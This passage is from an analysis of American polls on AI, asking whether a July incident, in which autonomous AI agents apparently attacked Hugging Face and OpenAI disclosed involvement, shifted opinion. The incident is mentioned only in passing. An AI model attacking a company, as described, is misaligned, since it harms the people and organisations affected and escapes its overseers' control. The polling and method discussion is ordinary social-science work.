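| Annenberg Public Policy Center: has the government done "(too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI? | Too little | 65% (February 17–March 20); 68% (June 16–July 19) | Not yet repeated |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: would you "(oppose) or (support) the construction of new data centers in your area"? | Oppose | 49% (February 17–March 20); 61% (June 16–July 19) | Not yet repeated |

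Only two questions were asked both before and after July 21, and neither result moved by more than two points. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change in pessimism could be anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, so a large jump is unlikely but a small one is possible.

In YouGov's results, the share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66 to 56 percent and the share of Democrats fell from 71 to 68, while the share of Independents rose from 59 to 65. Each party is a fraction of the sample, so these figures can swing by several points by chance. Still, if the news had alarmed the public, Republicans should not have become less worried.

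The biggest change in the table came before the disclosure. Opposition to local data centres rose by 11.8 points in four months (95 percent confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6), and by slightly more among people who answered both times. If Annenberg had started its second wave a few weeks later, some people would probably have attributed this rise to the incident. Support for more regulation rose by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance (interval -2.1 to 7.2). The last four days of interviews overlapped with Hugging Face's announcement, but outsiders could not yet have known that OpenAI was involved.

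### Comparing one pollster with another

Several organisations have asked about the pace of AI, but combining their results to fill the gaps may be misleading. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the AP-NORC results. The final column excludes respondents who gave no opinion.

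| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, published October 8 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The apparent ten-point fall in worry in the last column is not good evidence of a trend from February to October, and neither is the apparent lack of change in the "too fast" column. In Pew's poll 16 percent were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers, and people pushed to choose may well pick the middle one.

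Even one company's results vary with the question. In a YouGov poll on May 9–11, 71 percent said AI was advancing too fast. YouGov asked a similar question about three weeks later, in the poll shown in the first table, and the party figures there imply a total in the mid-sixties.

The answers a poll offers matter at least as much when the question is about harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that 39 percent thought AI did more harm than good, compared with Quinnipiac's 53 to 55 percent. But Gallup's respondents could also answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. The report gives no interview dates, so it is unclear whether the survey took place before or after July.

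Two other comparisons are invalid. In both March and September, 38 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were "very concerned", but the March question was about AI generally and the September question was about a threat to human survival. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the press release for the first wave, put the share of independents who wanted more regulation at 72 percent. The summer figure was 61 percent, but the August report recalculated the spring figure as 61 percent too, so the two waves show no change. The August report also counts people who named no party as independents, which probably explains the difference between the two spring figures.

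### Opinion had already soured

Most of the shift against AI in these polls came before July. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who answered "more harm" rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey on June 22–28, 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that trust fell in Morning Consult's daily polls between April 2025 and April 2026, even as more people used AI.

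This background makes any later rise hard to interpret. The earlier trend of roughly one point a month would have brought the share expecting more harm than good to about 61 percent by September with no incident at all, so even a six-point rise to that level would have been hard to attribute to the summer's news. Quinnipiac found 53 percent. The rise had probably already levelled off, since the attack on Hugging Face is very unlikely to have reassured people.

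Some measures had levelled off much earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks the share of people who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent. Most of these questions, but not all, showed Americans' views of AI worsening before July.

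### The rest of the autumn

By September there were signs of greater alarm. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September 18–21 poll, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That is close to what happened to Hugging Face, but without an answer to the same question from before July, it is unclear how much of the worry was new. CBS's May finding that most people expected AI to cut jobs can't serve as a baseline because it measured a different concern.

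YouGov's headline is the best evidence in these polls that something changed, but the incident is only one possible cause. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, after which public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, which President Trump opposed. Data centres became an issue in major races before the November midterm elections. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could mean the July attack, the resignation or both.

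The campaign should affect opinion differently from the incident, because an AI system attacking a company gives supporters of both parties the same reason to worry, whereas politicians give each party's supporters different reasons. In YouGov's polls on the pace of AI, the gap between Democrats and Republicans widened from 5 points in late May to 12 in late July. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. This pattern looks more like an effect of party politics than a shared reaction to an event. On Annenberg's question about regulation, though, the gap was already above 20 points in the spring and hardly changed by July, so the parties may have divided earlier on some questions than on others.

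Quinnipiac's September poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose autonomous agents, two months after autonomous agents had attacked a company. The coverage may not have reached most people, or it may have raised the share who chose agents from a lower level. Quinnipiac didn't ask the question in March, so there is no earlier figure to show whether that share changed.

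### An effect too small to see

News can change the minds of people who hear it without producing a detectable change in national polls. Suppose a quarter of adults heard about the attack, and the news newly convinced 12% of them that AI does more harm than good. That would be a large effect for a news story, but the national figure would rise by only three points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in Quinnipiac's poll.

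If agenda-setting researchers are right about what coverage does, its effects may be easier to find in how important people consider AI than in their opinions of it. Importance also has more room to rise. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

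Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name "the most important problem facing this country today". In the July poll, which ended on the 19th, less than half a percent of 1,200 adults named computers or technology, and the figure had not exceeded 1 percent in any earlier month of 2026. Even a rise to 3 percent in August would be distinguishable from sampling error because the base is so low. If the figure stayed below 1 percent through the autumn, the attack did not make AI a leading national concern, however many "warning shot" articles appeared. The category is a rough measure, though, since Gallup would presumably count someone who answered "jobs" because of AI under jobs.

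### Surveys that were running when the news broke

The strongest evidence could come from a survey that was already under way when OpenAI made its disclosure. Researchers can compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after, because the timing of the news was unrelated to the survey and little else changes within a few days.

No published study seems to have compared survey answers from before and after an AI incident, but the data exist. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports only combined results for 5,154 adults surveyed between July 5 and August 1. Fifty-nine percent wanted AI strictly regulated, and 30 percent were angry about AI, up from 19 percent in late 2024. These results don't show whether the incident contributed to the increase in anger, because more than half of the interview period had passed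 before July 21 and the anger could have grown at any time since late 2024.

If the interviews were spread evenly, about 2,950 people answered before July 21 and 2,200 from that day on. A comparison of groups this size could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points in support for strict regulation, or five after allowing for weighting. The Rutgers researchers already have the data to make this comparison.

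Because the sample came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and other traits, the researchers would have to guard in particular against possible differences between people who answered in the first week and those who filled the last places. They could adjust for those traits and repeat the comparison with a false date, such as July 13. If opinion also appeared to change on that date, the method would be picking up differences in who answered when. Answers to questions unrelated to AI should also show no change on July 21.

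Annenberg interviewed its summer sample in two halves, 652 people from June 16 to 28 and 668 from July 7 to 19. If the second half had started two weeks later, on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, the survey would have allowed a cleaner test of whether opinion changed. Morning Consult surveys people daily throughout the year, so a break in its trust figures in late July would be easy to see, but its published results stop in April.

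Any of these surveys would be more informative with a measure of attention. Annenberg asks how much people have "heard, read, or seen" about AI. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount was 78 percent in the spring and 76 percent in early summer, so attention was evidently not rising before the attack. If that share jumped in late July and worry rose with it, the coverage would be the most likely cause. If attention jumped but worry did not, people heard the news without becoming more worried. If neither rose, that would suggest the news reached few people.

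None of this would show whether the framing mattered, because all Americans lived through the same events that July. Researchers would need to ask respondents which outlets they used and code what those outlets published, as Boukes did with Dutch crisis news. They could then compare people whose usual news source reported only the attack with people whose source, like Time, also covered earlier incidents and gaps in the law. Asking about the incident by name would also help, since many regular Time readers probably missed that article.
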